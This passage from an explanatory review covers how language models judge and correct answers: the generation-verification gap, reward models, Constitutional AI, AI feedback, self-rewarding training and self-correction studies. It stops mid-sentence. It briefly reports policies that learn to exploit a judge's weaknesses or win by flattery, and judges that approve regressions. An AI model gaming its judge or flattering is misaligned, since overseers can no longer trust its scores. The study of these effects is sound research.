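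The researchers had chosen proofs on which a model's repeated verdicts disagreed, so error rates on ordinary proofs are probably lower. But a correct verdict did not always come with a correct reason. GPT-5.5 rejected 73 per cent of the invalid proofs, but the figure fell to 55 per cent when a rejection also had to match the experts' analysis. Wrong reasons matter when the generator revises its work using the judge's comments.

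### Measuring the gap

Yuda Song, Hanlin Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, studied what happens when a model filters its own answers. They define the generation-verification gap as

gap(G, V) = J(G weighted by V) − J(G)

where J is the average quality of the answers from generator G, and "weighted by V" means that answers count for more if judge V scores them highly. If the judge simply accepts or rejects, the gap is the verifier gain, calculated for each prompt and then averaged. They also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the room left for it. A generator that is already 99 per cent accurate can gain only one point, and its few remaining errors are likely to be subtle.

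The experiments used Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had only been pretrained, so that fine-tuning could not confound the results. Each model wrote 128 answers to every prompt and judged each answer once. The researchers compared several ways of judging, including the probability the model gave to the word "Correct", a score it gave after writing out its reasoning, and a knockout tournament between answers.

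On school and competition mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing from nearly all of these methods. With some methods, including scoring after written reasoning, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. When one model generated and another judged, the gap was larger with stronger judges and smaller with stronger generators, which Zhou and colleagues also found later.

The researchers also tested models on trivia questions and 288 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles. The table shows the results for three Qwen-2 models, with accuracy in per cent and gaps in percentage points.

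| Model size (parameters) | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

The trivia results fit the argument about factual recall. The Sudoku results are more surprising, because only the largest model benefited from a check that a short program could do perfectly. A task that is easy to check in theory can still be too hard for a particular model to check. Song and colleagues suggest, as an after-the-fact explanation, that most models' pretraining data included examples of people checking mathematics but not Sudoku.

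The gap also shrinks when a model is trained on its own filtered answers. It fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, whatever the model's size. The answers became less varied too, perhaps because the models failed to recognise rare correct ones.

For facts, by contrast, Davidson and colleagues found that models could confirm a fact before they could state it. They fine-tuned eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and tested them throughout training. When training moved on to other material, the models kept the ability to confirm facts longer than the ability to state them. When the researchers changed a fact, the models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one, so a model used as a judge at that point would pass outdated answers.

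They found a similar gap in commercial models. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right half the time. It accepted 80 per cent of correct scores and rejected 88 per cent of altered ones. The formula gives a gain of 37 points for these rates.

That figure probably overstates what GPT-5.4 would gain by checking its own answers, because the researchers supplied the wrong scores, whereas Song and colleagues' models judged their own mistakes. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the earlier trivia test showed no gap because the models had seen the facts often enough to both state and confirm them. But those models answered at most 41.5 per cent of the questions correctly, so the source of the wrong answers may be the better explanation, since a model can easily reject a wrong answer it would never have given.

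### Can models generate better than they judge?

In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued that models learn to generate more readily than they learn to understand. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets covering dialogue, summarising, common sense and other tasks. The models and people wrote their own answers in one version of each task and had to pick the right answer from a list in the other. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model did better than people at writing answers but worse than people at picking them.

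The models' choices were also unreliable when the options were similar. GPT-4 always picked the correct summary of a news article when the alternatives were about something else, but only 19 per cent of the time when they were subtly wrong. In a second experiment, both models often made errors when answering questions about passages they had just written.

These findings are consistent with a positive verifier gain. The paradox holds if a model understands less than a person who writes equally well, but such a model can still accept correct answers more often than wrong ones, which is all a positive gain requires.

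*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared how well the same model answers questions and judges answers. GPT-4 answered 88 per cent of 905 trivia questions correctly, but it judged three other models' answers correctly only 80 per cent of the time. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 79 and 62 per cent. PaLM-2, an older Google model, was the exception, scoring 66 per cent at answering and 70 per cent at judging.

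GPT-4 was still a useful judge. On the questions it had answered correctly, it accepted 79 per cent of the other models' correct answers and 20 per cent of their wrong ones. Keeping only the answers it accepted raised the share that were correct by 18 points, from about 74 per cent to 92 per cent. GPT-3.5 accepted 68 per cent of the wrong answers, and its gain was only 3 points. Comparing a model's accuracy as a generator with its accuracy as a judge therefore does not show whether the judging helps.

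Later work suggests that the abilities to generate and to judge are only loosely connected. In Kong and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59 on writing undergraduate-level proofs and the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 20.5, yet each rejected about 38 per cent of invalid proofs. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* cites research on software testing in which models were better at writing the expected result of a test than at telling which expected results were correct. Davidson and colleagues consider it an open question why judging is easier than generating on some tasks and harder on others.

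### Why a separate reward model can help

The gap may also explain why RLHF can outperform methods such as DPO, which train the policy directly on comparisons. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, because RLHF's reward model learns from the same comparisons, and processing data can lose information but not add it. They prove that if policies and reward models can represent the same set of reward functions and optimisation is perfect, both methods lead to the same policy.

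In practice, training through a reward model helped. The researchers trained Pythia models, a family of open research models, to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO as the optimiser for both routes. The direct route used a fixed set of comparisons. The other route first trained a reward model on the same comparisons. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model picked the best and worst as a new training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the route through the reward model had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher.

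Several simpler explanations did not account for the difference. Both routes used the same number of training steps and the same penalty for drifting from the reference model. Giving the policy nearly three times as many posts to summarise barely helped, so the benefit did not seem to come from extra samples alone. The reward model also improved a DPO-trained policy when all the comparisons came from a single earlier model, which counts against the idea that reward models simply make better use of varied data.

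Swamy and colleagues propose that the reward model is easier to learn than the policy because judging is simpler than generating. To prefer the correct median function, a judge has to notice how the finished code treats lists of even length, while the policy has to choose a suitable token at every step of writing it. Once the reward model has learned a fairly simple rule, reinforcement learning only has to search among policies that do well by that rule, instead of all possible policies.

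DPO does not get this advantage because its scores come from the policy's own token probabilities, so learning to judge means learning to generate. In the experiments, ordinary reward models predicted unseen preferences more accurately than models that computed their scores from token probabilities in this way. A reward model much smaller than the policy also picked the best of N summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than generating them.

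If the proposal is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than generating. The researchers first tested this by cutting the summaries to two words, which makes writing one almost a single choice. The reward model then improved the policy's win rate by about 1 point at most. Next they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by how many words it shares, in order, with a particular human-written one. A model has to know the human-written summary to judge by this standard, so it could simply copy that summary. The reward model brought no improvement in this test, although there was still room to improve, since another pass of direct training raised the score slightly.

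Both results fit the proposal, but neither proves it. Two-word summaries leave less room for improvement, and the study used only one task and one family of models. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

### Is it circular for a model to judge a model?

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) objects to the whole arrangement. An agent might call a tool named "risk expert", which is really another language model, and get back "High risk". Many agent frameworks record this reply the same way as the result of a database query. The guess is then treated as an observation merely because it passed through a trusted interface, which the paper calls semantic laundering.

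They support the objection with a theorem that makes three assumptions: the system treats statements from the agent and its tools alike, it records whatever a tool returns as an observation, and it lets generated statements influence which other statements it accepts. Under these assumptions, the system can accept one generated claim because of another, so the justification is circular. A stronger judge doesn't help, because its verdict is still a generated claim. They propose labeling tools by function. Sensors and database queries observe the world, calculations transform observations, and language models generate claims that should never count as observations.

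A system that records "tests passed" because a model read the code and approved it has made a mistake, however good the model is, because a verdict is not an observation. Park and Choi's pilot experiment showed the danger when its strong judge approved many regressions.

Romanchuk and Bondar go further and call such judging structurally unsound, but they offer no measurements. We can measure whether a verdict carries information. In the worked example, the odds that an answer is right are 60 to 40, or 1.5, before judging. Acceptance multiplies these odds by t / f. With t at 90 per cent and f at 30 per cent, the odds become 4.5, which matches the table's 82 per cent. If the judge merely repeated the generator's assessment, it would accept right and wrong answers equally often, and the odds would stay at 1.5. A positive gain therefore shows that the verdict carried information about which answers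 were correct.

Judging can be easier than generating even when one model does both jobs. In Song and colleagues' Sudoku experiment, the 72-billion-parameter model filtered its own solutions with no outside help, and accuracy rose from 8.8 to 25.8 per cent. The model gained by doing further work on the facts it already had, as a person does when checking their own arithmetic.

As the objection implies, such a measurement needs correct answers that come from outside the models, as they did for the Sudoku puzzles. If another language model supplied them, an error shared by all the models would be scored as correct, and so would the judge's decision to accept it. The measurement also has to use the generator that the judge will work with, since Qwen2.5-72B's success with Llama-3.1-8B's mistakes would have been a poor guide to how it handled Qwen3-32B's.

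## How can one model be trained on its own judgements?

In the Sudoku experiment, the largest Qwen model could pick out its own correct solutions. Developers can use such judgements to train a model as well as to filter its answers. In AI feedback, a language model supplies the preference labels or scores that people supply in RLHF. The judge may be the model being trained, another model of the same size or a larger one.

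### Critics that help human judges

In an early step towards AI feedback, people still made the final judgement. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI models to write short summaries that answer questions about a passage, and to criticise such summaries. Each model learned both tasks from human-written examples, so the generator and the critic had the same weights.

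Labellers then looked for flaws in summaries, either alone or with eight critiques from the model. They reported about 50 per cent more flaws with the critiques. Some of these could have been false complaints that the labellers accepted too readily, so the researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Labellers found this flaw 27 per cent of the time alone and 45 per cent with help. The people who wrote these summaries considered about the same share of criticisms valid in both cases (73 and 71 per cent).

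Unaided labellers found something to criticise in 54 per cent of the model's own summaries, and aided labellers did so in 78 per cent. Human preference labels can therefore be lenient even on a fairly easy task.

Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model generates, discriminates and criticises. They measured generation by the average quality of one answer. For discrimination, the model estimated the probability that each of two answers contained a flaw, and they measured the quality of the answer with the lower estimate. For criticism, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person or a program checked whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and they selected the answer with the less serious flaw.

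Discrimination worked better than criticism on summaries and on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that requires finding true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions. A model that discriminates better than it criticises may suspect that the median function is faulty, yet complain only about its variable names. Criticism worked better than discrimination on six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions. The procedure slightly favours criticism, because the model can guess at a flaw and have someone else confirm it.

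On summaries, the difference did not shrink as models grew. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not include in their critiques. Some of that knowledge may be of little use, such as recognising the style of a labeller who tends to write poor summaries. Training on a model's choices can still draw on knowledge missing from its critiques, but people can check a stated reason more easily than a choice given without one.

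### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used written criticism in one stage of training and only choices between answers in the next. They wanted to train an Anthropic assistant to avoid harmful answers without asking people to label any as harmful, so they wrote 16 short principles, the "constitution", and a few worked examples.

The first stage starts with a model trained with RLHF only to be helpful. When a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, this model recommends an app. Asked in the same conversation to identify anything harmful in its answer, it replies that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. It then rewrites the answer to advise against hacking. The model criticises and revises its answer four times, each time using a randomly chosen principle.

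Bai and colleagues had a helpful model critique and revise its own answers to 182,831 prompts, most of them written by a model. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the prompts and revised answers, without the critiques. To keep the new model helpful, they also trained it on the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.

Writing a critique first made small models' revisions less harmful but made hardly any difference for large models. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were usually less harmful than the original answers. A large model probably needed only the instruction to remove harmful content. Bai and colleagues kept the critique step mainly because it might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

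In the second stage, the newly fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate "feedback model" receives the conversation, one principle and the two answers, labelled A and B. Its probabilities for the tokens A and B, rescaled to add up to 1, become the preference label. If p is the probability of A, the reward model trains to reduce

loss = −p · log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − p) · log σ(r(B) − r(A))

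This loss is lowest when r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p)). For a label of 0.7, the loss is therefore lowest when the scores differ by 0.85. Rounding the label up to 1 leaves the loss with no lowest point, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Bai and colleagues found that the unrounded labels worked much better.

When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, it became almost certain of its choice nearly every time. Limiting its probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent, which corresponds to a score difference of at most 0.41, kept the policy from learning to give extreme answers.

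The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The rest of the training followed ordinary RLHF.

| Step | Model that performs it | Relation to the model that wrote the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Criticise and revise answers | Helpful-only model | Same weights, same conversation |
| Choose between two answers | Pretrained model, or the helpful-only model when it reasons first | Different weights, new context |
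| Score answers during reinforcement learning | Reward model | Different weights, partly trained on human labels |

The judge and the generator are therefore the same model only in the first stage. In the second stage they have different weights, though all the models came from Anthropic's series.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting policy as more harmless than one trained on human labels for both harmlessness and helpfulness, and it lost little helpfulness. But the comparison probably favoured the AI labels, because evaluators were told to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, while the older human labels used to train the other policy had probably rewarded evasiveness. The AI judge's instructions may therefore account for part of the improvement. Developers can change those instructions by rewriting a few sentences, whereas changing what human labellers should prefer means collecting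 new labels.

### Are AI labels as good as human labels?

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) directly compared human labels with the AI labels used in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The researchers trained the smallest model in Google's PaLM 2 family on three tasks, using either existing human labels or labels from the largest PaLM 2 model. The largest model compared each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results because the order affected its choice. People then evaluated the trained models.

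| Measure | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the supervised model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the supervised model's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless (supervised model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

The differences on the first two tasks were not statistically significant, and people had no clear preference when they compared the two policies directly. Both policies wrote longer answers than the supervised model, but they still did better than it after adjusting for length. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling. Combining AI and human labels did not improve on human labels alone.

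The judge agreed with human preferences on 78 per cent of summary comparisons. That is slightly above the 73 to 77 per cent agreement among people in Stiennon and colleagues' project, but the judge's test included only comparisons in which the human labeller had been confident. The smallest PaLM 2 model, the same size as the policy, agreed with people 62.7 per cent of the time.

Even so, people preferred a policy trained on the small judge's labels to the supervised model 68 per cent of the time. With the large judge's labels the figure was 71 per cent, which was not significantly higher. A reward model trained on thousands of comparisons can average out a judge's random mistakes, but not its consistent ones. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) likewise proposes training a small model on some labelled comparisons and then using it to label the rest.

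Lee and colleagues also removed the reward model and had the small judge score each answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The score is the average of the ten numbers, weighted by their probabilities:

s(y | x) = Σ i · P(i | y, x)

If the judge is equally likely to give the median function a 7 or an 8, the score is 7.5, which the system rescales to between −1 and 1. Training the policy directly on these scores worked better than training a reward model on the small judge's labels. When people compared summaries, they preferred those from the policy trained on direct scores 60 per cent of the time.

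The same method produced helpful replies that people preferred to the original model's replies 66 per cent of the time. In that experiment, the judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint, so a stronger judge can't explain the improvement.

### Is AI feedback better than AI demonstrations?

Developers often use a stronger model as the judge, but they could instead ask that model to write the answers. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches. Many open models at the time learned first from answers written by GPT-3.5 and then from preferences given by the stronger GPT-4. The second step typically raised their win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, by more than 10 percentage points.

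But supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4's own answers to the same prompts did as well as or better than training with AI feedback for every base model tested. When GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the comparisons, the preference step added little or nothing. Results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4. Much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback had come from using a better model to judge the comparisons than to write the demonstrations.

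GPT-4 evaluated the answers using the same instructions it had used to label the training data, which should have helped the policies trained on feedback. But it may also have favoured answers written in its own style, which would have helped the policies that imitated it.

Sharma and colleagues illustrated a possible reason with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers. The teacher's typical answer ranks around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Even a judge that labels the student's answers by their true quality has few good ones to reward, so the student improves more by copying the teacher. This explains only part of the main result, because each comparison in that experiment included an answer from the teacher. The base model also mattered. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1 per cent when it learned from comparisons that included its own answers, and 68.5 per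 cent when the comparisons included answers from the weaker Llama 7B. Llama 7B stayed below 48 per cent with either set.

Sharma and colleagues limit their conclusion to AI feedback. People may not put much effort into writing demonstrations and can often recognise a better answer than they would write, so human comparisons can still help. The objection is also weaker when a model judges itself, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment with a single checkpoint. The model has no stronger teacher to copy, and training it on a random sample of its own answers would, on average, leave it unchanged. Its verdicts help by identifying which of those answers to learn from.

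### Self-rewarding models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, repeated this kind of training so that the judge could improve along with the generator. They started with Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. Each further round had four steps:

1. A fixed model writes new prompts.
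2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The current model scores each answer out of 5 three times, giving its reasons, and a program averages the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair, and DPO trains the next model on all the pairs.

The next model then becomes both generator and judge. In the table, round 1 is the model after supervised fine-tuning, before any training on its own scores.

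| Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of answers | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| MT-Bench score out of 10 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| MT-Bench score for mathematics, code and reasoning | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |

The model improved as a judge even though the new rounds added no examples of judging. But most of its ability to judge came from the initial examples. Without them, it agreed with human rankings only 65.1 per cent of the time. The model had written the verdicts in those examples itself, but Yuan and colleagues had kept only the ones that agreed with human rankings.

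Length may explain some of the higher win rates. By round 3, the answers were 2.3 times as long as in round 1, and judges often prefer longer answers. The researchers confirmed the trend in win rates in blind comparisons, but used only 50 prompts and did the judging themselves. Scores on several knowledge and reasoning tests fell slightly between rounds 1 and 3. Accuracy on school mathematics, for example, fell from 60.3 to 57.7 per cent.

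Yuan and colleagues ran only three rounds of training and expected the improvement to level off. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, attributes this plateau to the judge. If judging does not improve as quickly as answering, the feedback stops improving, and the policy may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of filtering a model's own answers similarly fell almost to zero within two or three rounds.

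A follow-up method called Meta-Rewarding trains the judge as well. The model takes on a third role, "meta-judge", in which it evaluates its own verdicts, and it then learns to produce the better ones. This gives the judge a training signal, but the signal still comes from the same model. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses the small gains in mathematics by having the model judge individual steps of a solution instead of the whole answer.

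*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers a theory of a simpler loop, in which an answer's reward is the log probability that the current model gives it. Using this reward in the formula behind DPO, with the current model as the reference, gives

π_next(y | x) ∝ π_current(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

Each round therefore makes likely answers more likely, whether or not they are correct. With β = 1, a model that writes the correct median function 60 per cent of the time and the faulty one otherwise will write the correct one 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69 per cent, of the time after one round. If it starts at 40 per cent, the share falls to 31 per cent. Yuan and colleagues' judge could do better because it wrote out its reasons before scoring, which could reveal that a likely answer was wrong.

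### Kimi K2's self-critique reward

Later systems tie a model's judgement of its own work to something external, often written criteria called rubrics. Lambert describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without verifiable answers.

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, trained K2 with two sources of reward. For mathematics, logic and code, the rewards come mainly from known answers and tests. For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 writes several answers and compares them in pairs. It learned to make these comparisons from human and other preference data during supervised fine-tuning.

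K2's judge applies three sets of rubrics. One contains the general values Moonshot wants the assistant to have, and another contains criteria that Moonshot's staff wrote for particular kinds of task. The third is meant to stop the policy from winning by flattery or self-promotion. According to a DigitalOcean tutorial, it rules out opening praise and passages that justify the answer.

During reinforcement learning, K2 also answers problems with checkable solutions, and the critic keeps learning from the results. Moonshot reasons that as the critic gets better at recognising correct solutions, it will also get better at judging essays and advice. The frequent updates should help the critic adapt as K2's answers change.

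The rewards then enter the following loss, averaged over several answers to the same prompt:

loss = (r(x, y) − r̄(x) − τ · log[π(y | x) / π_old(y | x)])²

Here r̄ is the average reward for those answers and π_old is the policy that generated them. The loss is zero when the answer's log probability has changed by (r − r̄) / τ. So if the critic rates the faulty version of a function above the correct one, training makes the faulty version more likely, as it would with a separate reward model.

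Moonshot reports improvements in creative writing, complex reasoning and understanding what users want, but it doesn't separate the effect of the self-critique reward from that of the other training. It also refers to a "K2 actor" and a "K2 critic" without making clear whether they share weights throughout reinforcement learning.

### URPO and the case for merging

In *URPO* (Unified Reward and Policy Optimization), Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the generator, or "player", and the critic, or "referee", in one set of weights and compared this with using a separate judge. They give three reasons for combining the roles. A single model needs less memory and a simpler training process than two. A referee that keeps learning is less likely to fall behind an improving player. Practice in one role may also help in the other, since solving a problem and marking a solution require some of the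 same knowledge.

URPO trains on three kinds of data with GRPO, the method that compares several answers to the same prompt. On reasoning problems, a program checks the player's answers. On preference data, the referee scores several existing answers, and its reward depends on how well its ranking matches the correct one:

τ = 2 / (N(N − 1)) · Σ sign[(sᵢ − sⱼ)(gᵢ − gⱼ)]

The sum runs over all pairs of the N answers, s is the referee's score and g is the correct order. If A is better than B and B is better than C, but the referee gives them scores of 8, 5 and 6 respectively, it ranks two of the three pairs correctly and its reward is (1 + 1 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. The reward ranges from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one.

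On open-ended prompts, the model writes eight answers, then scores all of them in a single new prompt. Those scores are its rewards for writing the answers. For the first 100 training steps, the model trains only on reasoning and preference data, so that it has some skill at judging before it scores its own answers.

The strongest rival pipeline used the same GRPO method with a separate judge that also wrote its scores as text. In the table, the instruction scores come from AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as the judge, and the mathematics scores are averages over several tests.

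| Starting model | Instructions, separate judge | Instructions, URPO | Mathematics, separate judge | Mathematics, URPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.2 | 44.8 | 32.7 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.8 | 39.3 | 39.8 | 39.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with extra reasoning training | 36.2 | 41.5 | 26.4 | 27.4 |

The merged model followed instructions better in all three cases, but it was clearly better at mathematics only with Qwen2.5. Lu and colleagues highlight a 36 per cent relative gain on the AIME competition problems, which is a rise from 12.1 to 16.5 per cent, or fewer than three extra problems out of 60.

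The URPO paper also reports that its model became a better judge than the separate reward model it replaced, scoring 85.2 against 83.6 on RewardBench, a test of reward models. But the version that scored 85.2 had trained without open-ended prompts, so it had never judged its own answers for a reward. It also scored only 31.4 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. The version that followed instructions best came from a separate training run.

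The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of merging, because the separate judge had trained only on preference data, while the version that scored 85.2 had also learned from reasoning problems. Lu and colleagues think the reasoning data improved that version's judgement, and suggest adding such data when training separate judges too. Yet a version with open-ended prompts in place of the reasoning problems scored almost as well (84.7). Both versions gained mostly on difficult chat comparisons and did slightly worse than the separate judge on reasoning.

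Human preference data made a much larger difference. Without it, the merged model's RewardBench score fell to 62.4, not far above the untrained base model's 57.2, so checkable problems and self-scoring were not enough to produce a good judge of open-ended answers in this experiment. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on mathematics and code to keep such a judge accurate, although K2 also started with preference data and was a much larger model.

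### Should the judge change during training?

A judge can keep up with the policy without sharing its weights. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) describes a system for improving agents that revises the judge's rubric between rounds. A model reads reports of successful and failed runs and proposes criteria that should distinguish them. If an old criterion gives the same verdict on nearly every run, the model replaces it with a sharper one, or drops the concern if it was not a real problem.

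*Reward Engine* (2026) takes the opposite approach and keeps the judge fixed while the system uses it. Beforehand, the developers test the judge on counterexamples and repair its mistakes. After each repair, the judge must also pass the cases collected so far, much as programmers rerun old tests after changing their code.

A fixed judge makes progress easier to measure, because the same answer should get about the same score at the start and end of training. If the judge changes, a higher average score may mean that the answers have improved or that the judge has become more lenient. The self-rewarding and URPO experiments could tell these apart only because they were checked separately using other models, human rankings and problems with known answers.

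## Can a model find its own errors, and does a fresh context help?

Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model learned from its own judgments, as did URPO. Users more often ask a model to check its work while its weights stay fixed. The same network then writes and checks the answer, so any improvement must come from the instructions, the extra computation or a change in the context.

### The critique-and-revise loop

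Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, set out this loop as three prompts to one model M. The first asks for an answer to a request x. The second asks for feedback on the current answer, and the third asks for a revision:

feedback_t = M(feedback prompt, x, y_t)

y_t+1 = M(revision prompt, x, y_0, feedback_0, …, y_t, feedback_t)

Here y_t is the answer after t revisions. The revision prompt includes every earlier answer and comment, to help the model avoid repeating a mistake. The loop ends after four rounds, or earlier if the feedback lists no remaining problems.

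The feedback prompt contains example comments that identify a passage and propose a change. For the median function, "average the two middle elements when the length is even" would be such a comment, while "make the code more accurate" is too general. When ChatGPT rewrote texts to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with general feedback and 0 with no feedback. The differences were much smaller when it sped up code (27.5, 26.0 and 24.8).

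Across seven tasks and several OpenAI models, the loop raised scores by about 20 points on average. GPT-4's score for writing a sentence that contained 20 to 30 given concepts rose from 15 to 45, and the share of programs it sped up rose from 27 to 36 per cent. Its dialogue score rose the most, from 25.4 to 74.6, but the two figures appear to be shares of the same head-to-head comparisons. That makes the gain look larger than it was, because equally good answers would have scored 50 each.

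On school mathematics problems, the feedback loop added at most 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94 per cent of the solutions. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

### Revision without outside feedback

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested the same sequence of answering, reviewing and answering again, and found that accuracy usually fell. The table shows some of their results in per cent.

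| Model and test | First answer | After one revision | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| Llama 2, school mathematics | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

Earlier studies had reported gains on these tests, but they used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. The effect of a revision is

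change in accuracy = share of answers corrected − share of answers spoiled

With the answer key, the system never revises a correct answer, so the second term is zero. GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose to 89.7 per cent this way. Without the key, GPT-3.5 kept its answer to about three quarters of the mathematics problems, and its revisions made more correct answers wrong than they fixed.

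Part of the fall in accuracy came from the wording of the review prompt. The default prompt asked Llama 2 to report "any serious problems", and one revision cut its accuracy in mathematics from 62.0 to 43.5 per cent. With a more neutral request to verify the answer and explain, accuracy fell only to 58.0 per cent.

Huang and colleagues also questioned one of Self-Refine's successes. The task was to write a sentence using given concepts, and the feedback prompt described the requirements more fully than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues moved those requirements into the first prompt, the initial answers scored 81.8, compared with a published 67.0 for Self-Refine's revised answers. Revising the better answers lowered the score to 75.1.

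A fair test must also account for the extra computation that criticism uses. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised each other's solutions over two rounds produced nine answers per problem and solved 83.0 per cent of school mathematics problems. A majority vote among nine independent answers solved 88.2 per cent.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, applied similar standards to the wider literature. They checked whether each study started from the best answer the model could give with the information its critic had. No study that met this standard showed reliable gains from prompted self-feedback, except on unusually suitable tasks, such as those whose answers split into parts that the model can check separately. Correction also worked with reliable outside feedback, such as from a code interpreter, and after fine-tuning on large amounts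 of data. They concluded that the bottleneck was producing the feedback, because models often failed to recognise what was wrong.

### Do reasoning models do better?

Those studies mostly tested models from 2023 or earlier. Developers now train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. These models often notice and fix mistakes along the way, so they might also be better than earlier models at reviewing finished answers.

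*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models, many of them reasoning models, on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and GPT-4.1 judged whether an answer met them. The models could revise their answers over five turns without being told what was missing. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points, reaching 31.3 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. Changes among the commercial reasoning models ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 2.6.

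When the researchers told the models which criteria they had failed, most of the large models scored above 90 per cent by the fifth turn. Claude Opus 4.1 rose by 79.7 points to 98.4. Lee and colleagues concluded that the models could make the necessary changes but could not identify them, a conclusion that agrees with the 2024 survey. The contrast overstates the problem somewhat, because the guided models received the criteria that determined their scores, and a sound answer can still omit something the criteria require.

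Unguided revision did improve Claude Sonnet 4's answers to AIME competition mathematics, and it noticeably improved some models' answers in law. *RefineBench* shows little further gain on an easier mathematics test where the first answers left little to correct. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) also found only small gains with DeepSeek-V3, which learned some of its reasoning habits from the R1 series. The paper's explanation is that such models already correct much of their work before they answer, so an extra round adds computation but few corrections.

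Detecting an error and correcting it are also separate abilities. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) collected three models' wrong solutions to mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 82 per cent of its 168 wrong solutions as wrong but corrected only 27 per cent without help. A Claude model recognised 10 per cent of its 148 wrong solutions yet corrected 29 per cent, presumably because solving a problem again sometimes works even when the model hasn't detected an error. The detection figures cover only wrong solutions, so a model that rejected everything would score 100 per cent. They therefore don't show how useful the models would be as judges.

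### Errors in the model's own turn

A chat model's context marks each passage as the user's or the model's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, used this distinction to test whether models leave errors uncorrected because they lack the knowledge or because they don't apply it. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, then let the model continue. When the user's message said that 1 + 1 is 3, a model explained that the answer is 2. When the same statement was in the model's own answer, the model stopped there without correcting it.

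Tsui calls this difference the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

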